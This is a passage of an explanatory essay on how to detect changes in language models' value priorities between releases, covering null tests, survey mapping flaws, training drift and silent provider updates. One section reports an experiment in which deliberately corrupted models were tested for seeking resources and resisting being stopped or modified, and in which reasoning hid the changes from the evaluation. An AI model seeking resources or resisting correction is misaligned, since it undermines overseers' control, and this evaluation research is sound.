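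Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question for this reason. He treats each set of six as one unit in his statistics, since answers to paraphrases of one question tend to agree. Running Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire a thousand times would show very precisely how a model answers the two or three items for each value, but not how it would answer other questions about the same value.

There are also 45 pairs of values to compare. If a researcher tests each pair at the 5% level, about two will appear to have changed by chance even when the versions are identical. Choosing a few important pairs in advance, such as security and self-direction, avoids most of this problem.

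Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, applied a similar check to real releases, although their tests measured truthfulness, fairness and safety instead of values. They gave the same 200 items from each of five benchmarks to three successive generations of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). From one generation to the next, the score on a benchmark rose or fell by an average of 8.00 percentage points.

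To find out how much of this was noise, Fan and colleagues simulated scores with no drift. For each question format, they pooled the scores of all three generations, drew new random scores as though every generation had that pooled rate of correct answers, and measured the changes again. The average change over 5,000 simulations was 2.22 points, so the real changes were about 3.6 times as large as chance would produce. The simulation assumes that scores are independent, which is not quite true when every model answers the same items, so Fan and colleagues treat the ratio as a rough guide, not a significance test.

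Almost half the changes (47.5%) were declines. For example, Qwen's truthfulness score rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%. If scores on fixed benchmarks with right answers can rise and fall this much, we can't assume that an older version's value profile holds for its successor.

### The ten values in 106 models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, a different team from the one that wrote the dilemmas about dams and athletes, compared Schwartz's ten values across many more releases. They surveyed 106 models, 23 of them closed and 83 open, but did not use any of Schwartz's questionnaires. They worked in five steps:

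1. They took 242 questions about religion, politics, economics and society from the World Values Survey, which about 95,000 people had answered between 2017 and 2022.
2. They set each question in 625 different backgrounds, which combined four kinds of circumstance, such as economic pressure and social hierarchy, at five levels each. Every model thus answered about 150,000 questions.
3. They asked five language models which of Schwartz's values each survey question expressed, and went with the majority.
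4. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each value.
5. They scored the human respondents in the same way and placed people and models on one two-dimensional map.

They conclude that successive releases in a family have different value profiles and that researchers should always record the model version. The table gives their results for GPT models. The first distance is between the model's ten scores and those of the average person, and the second is the distance between their positions on the map.

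| Version | Top three values | Distance in ten values | Distance on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism | 1.08 | – |
| GPT-4o | Stimulation, universalism, achievement | 0.95 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Stimulation, hedonism, self-direction | 1.03 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism | 0.97 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | – | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 4.8 |

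The models' distance from people shows no steady trend across versions. On the map, GPT-5.1 is much farther from people than GPT-5 is, and GPT-5.2 is about as far away as GPT-4.1. The two measures also disagree about GPT-5, which is slightly farther from the average person than GPT-4o across the ten values but considerably nearer on the map. The mapping method, UMAP, is designed to keep similar profiles close together and does not preserve long distances well, so distances on the map are a poor measure of drift.

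The Qwen and Llama families are no more regular. For Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the distance from the average person on the map is 5.4 in the first generation and 7.1, 4.1 and 5.6 in the next three. Zhang, Chen and colleagues write that Qwen's later models lie progressively farther from people, but these figures do not support that. Llama models of similar size went from 2.9 to 4.0, then to 2.3 and 1.7. These distances cannot measure how much one version differs from the next, because two versions can be equally far from the average person in different directions.

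They also find that a model's answers become more concentrated from one generation to the next, most clearly between GPT-2 and GPT-5, and they interpret this as values "crystallising". Part of the effect may have a simpler cause. OpenAI did not train GPT-2 to follow instructions, so many of its answers to a survey question are probably close to random and therefore widely spread.

The main weakness is in the third step. All five models agreed that a question about the importance of friends in one's life expresses stimulation and conformity. Friendship belongs under benevolence, if anywhere. With this mapping, a model that says friends are very important scores higher on stimulation and conformity but not on benevolence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues take the unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence, but models that learned from similar texts can make the same mistake.

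The human results suggest that this error was not isolated. Under the same mapping, people worldwide rank universalism first and power second, but power came last in Schwartz and Bardi's national samples. The World Values Survey also asks about specific matters such as religion and politics, which Schwartz distinguishes from values. The scoring as described leaves out centring, so a version that became more inclined to agree with everything could score higher on several values at once.

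Comparing versions is still informative when the mapping from answers to values is faulty, because the same faults affect every version. If GPT-5's answers differ from GPT-4o's, something about the model has changed, but the mapping does not reliably show which value changed. For example, an apparent rise in stimulation may be a rise in concern for friends.

### Other comparisons of models and releases

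Other research conflicts with the top rankings in the table. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) gave models moral dilemmas that became harder step by step and ranked the values their choices favoured. The usual order, from highest to lowest, was universalism, benevolence, security, self-direction, conformity, tradition, achievement, stimulation, power and hedonism. GPT-4o-mini is not among the three exceptions the paper lists, so hedonism should be its lowest value or close to it. In the 106-model study, stimulation is GPT-4o-mini's highest value and hedonism its second-highest.

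*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that applies psychological tests to models, also describes a profile closer to the one from the dilemmas, with high universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and low power and achievement. In *Value Portrait*, benevolence, security and self-direction ranked highest for most of the 44 models. Comparing an old version's profile from one of these studies with a new version's profile from another would show a large change in values that came entirely from the method.

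*The Staircase of Ethics* also shows why order and distance need to be reported separately. As the dilemmas became harder from step to step, the order of the values stayed much the same, but the strength of the preferences changed. Claude's universalism score rose from 0.268 to 0.339, and GLM-4-Air's benevolence score fell from 0.232 to 0.136. Each change occurred within a single version, so two versions tested at different steps could appear to differ by as much.

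The review concludes that models' value orientations change across versions as well as between families, and that larger models with more safety training generally score higher on socially desirable values. Research based on other theories of morality has found similar differences between models. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped to develop, traces moral judgements to a few basic concerns such as care and fairness. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models rely on different foundations from one another and from a representative human sample, and that these differences grow as models become more capable. Newer versions are usually more capable, so we would expect their priorities to drift, but comparing different models does not establish how any one of them changed.

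Work by Naser (2026) may come closest to addressing successive releases. According to Kaplan, Naser traced changes in moral values across the released versions of 14 models. Kaplan criticizes this and similar studies for not stating how small a change their methods could detect.

### When training moves a model's stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked changes in models' values during training. They focused on post-training, also called assistant training. In its first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, preference optimisation, it is shown pairs of answers and learns which one people prefer.

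They saved checkpoints of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout both stages and asked each checkpoint 550 questions on eleven topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. Each checkpoint answered every question five times. GPT-4o then judged how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and two of the researchers agreed with its judgements in 92 of the 100 cases they checked.

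Fine-tuning had large effects early on. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and it came close to its final peak within the first 9% of training steps. Training the same starting model on Alpaca, a set of artificial task instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The difference must come from the training data. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides, so the model probably learned neutrality from them.

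Preference optimisation changed the model's stances less than fine-tuning did. Bhatia and colleagues applied three common methods to a standard set of preference data and measured stances on abortion, immigration and climate change. Most moved by 0.20 or less. They call these changes minimal, although the largest, a rise of 0.27 in support on climate change, is not negligible beside the 0.38 from fine-tuning. They attribute the small changes to the standard data, in which the preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same values, so the model gets little information about which values to favour. When they used artificial pairs with clearly contrasting values, preference optimisation could move the model's stances, by amounts that depended on the method.

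Two releases often differ in their fine-tuning data, so a developer could change a model's stances without intending to. However, a change in stance may not reflect a change in value priorities. If a model moves from neutrality to supporting immigration, it may be giving more weight to universalism or less to security, or it may only be more likely to express an opinion. Asking about immigration cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a series of trade-offs between universalism and security might.

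### Changes that an overall score or a reasoning setting can hide

To check whether his method could detect real changes, Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. He then tested whether the models tried to expand their own resources, accepted being stopped or modified, and refused harmful requests. The first two tests had 30 questions each, with six paraphrases of every question, and the third had 35 questions without paraphrases.

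This modest number of questions was enough to reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the tested model's own variation rather than from the AI judge that scored its answers, so a researcher who wants more precision should add questions before looking for a better judge. Kaplan also argues that a judge's biases cancel out when it scores both versions, as long as the biases stay the same. Switching to a newer judge between versions removes that protection.

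In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven dimensions of behaviour. The overall score did not change, even though two of the dimensions had clearly shifted. A rank correlation is also a single overall score, so version B's 0.927 can hide an important reversal in the same way.

The results for Qwen3.5-9B depended on whether it wrote out its reasoning before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice until harmful advice made up more than three-quarters of the training data. A clear change appeared at 90%. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. Its internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, changed steadily throughout.

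Kaplan infers that reasoning overrides inclinations that the training has altered. Filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text hid roughly half as much of the change as real reasoning did, though he is less certain of that estimate. Some of the effect may therefore come from simply having a reasoning phase. He tested only two small models and caused the drift on purpose, so the size of the effect in ordinary releases is unknown.

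Reasoning affects Schwartz scores too. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues told models to think step by step, hedonism rose by 0.056 and achievement by 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, while power fell by 0.014. These shifts are small, but comparing an old version that answers directly with a new one that reasons by default would mix them with any change in priorities. *Value Portrait* found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, scored significantly higher on benevolence than the average of the other GPT models. This difference may come from the reasoning, the training or both, and the simplest way to separate them is to test one model with reasoning on and off.

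### Changes behind an unchanged name

A provider can also change a model without renaming it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. Kaplan points out that they also measured how often a single version gave a different answer when asked again, which was 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for the other. He also cites a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

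Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated the same test over a longer period. Models from five providers decided whether to invest in a startup, and how much, when the founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total. By the second round, the providers had retired two of the four models from the first, and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth was still available under its old identifier, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly.

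Every model gave more money to founders from elite universities in all three rounds. In the model with the unchanged identifier, this preference shrank to about four-fifths of its original size. The successors of the retired models also had the preference, to different degrees, and one of them funded these founders more often instead of giving them larger amounts. By analogy, a new version may keep the order of its predecessor's values but change the distances between them. Facchini tested only one kind of decision, and a preference for elite graduates is not one of Schwartz's values, but the audit compares actual choices, which most value surveys do not.

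Facchini distinguishes two causes. The provider may keep the model and change how it runs, for example with new safety filters or default settings, or it may put another model behind the same identifier. The user sees the same name either way. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, but they did not keep to the promised period in the two instances that Facchini could check.

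A difference between two dates still needs a null test, as *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) illustrates. Liu used GPT-4o to judge another model's answers and measured how strongly the preferences resulting from one type of task carried over to another. In May 2026 the effect was strong in all eight repetitions. In June, with the same dated model identifier, it was zero in all eight. Liu concludes that OpenAI had silently updated the model.

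However, Liu had accessed GPT-4o through an intermediary. On 27 June, a repeat through a different service again produced a strong effect, close to the one in May. A permanent update by OpenAI would not explain that. The intermediary may have sent some requests to another model or handled them differently, so results can depend on the service researchers use to access a model.

### What a sound comparison reports

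Fan and colleagues recommend that a published score should carry the exact checkpoint and the date of the test. Facchini wants every response from a provider to identify the version that produced it, and new audits whenever a model changes instead of at fixed intervals. For a comparison of value priorities, a reader would also need:

- the instruction, the wordings of the questions, the order of the answers, the temperature and the reasoning setting, all the same for both versions
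- the route to the model, and the version of any judge
- each version's average rating and its ten raw and centred scores, with the number of ties
- the reversed pairs, the gaps between them and their places on the circle
- the result of the null test and the smallest change that the survey could detect
- separate results for questionnaires, forced trade-offs and ordinary replies

With this information, a reader can tell which of several claims the evidence supports.

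| Result | Claim that it supports |
|---|---|
| The differences are no larger than in the null test | Any change is smaller than the survey could detect |
| All the ratings rise or fall together, or bunch towards the middle, while forced choices stay the same | The new version uses the rating scale differently |
| Gaps between values change by more than noise, but only in one kind of test | The new version expresses different priorities in that kind of test |
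| The same gaps change in the same direction in questionnaires, trade-offs and ordinary replies, across wordings and with reasoning on and off | The new version has different values |

The second row is the least certain because the same pattern could mean that the model now cares less about everything. Ordinary replies might help decide between the two explanations, since a model that cared less about everything should also mention each of the ten values less often when unprompted.

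The last row sets a demanding standard, since questionnaires, dilemmas and ordinary replies can produce different rankings of values even within a single version. The test requires the same shift, such as security gaining on self-direction, to appear in all three between the old version and the new, but the rankings themselves can differ. If a model's value system is the pattern of priorities it shows across settings, a change in one setting alters part of that pattern, and a careful report would name the setting instead of saying that the model's values have changed.

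The evidence on Version B is one invented set of questionnaire ratings. If the gap of 0.8 held up under a null test and several rewordings, a researcher could say that the new version expresses a stronger preference for security when it fills in a questionnaire. To say more, the researcher would have to test both versions on dilemmas between safety and freedom, and read what each tells a user who is thinking of leaving a steady job.
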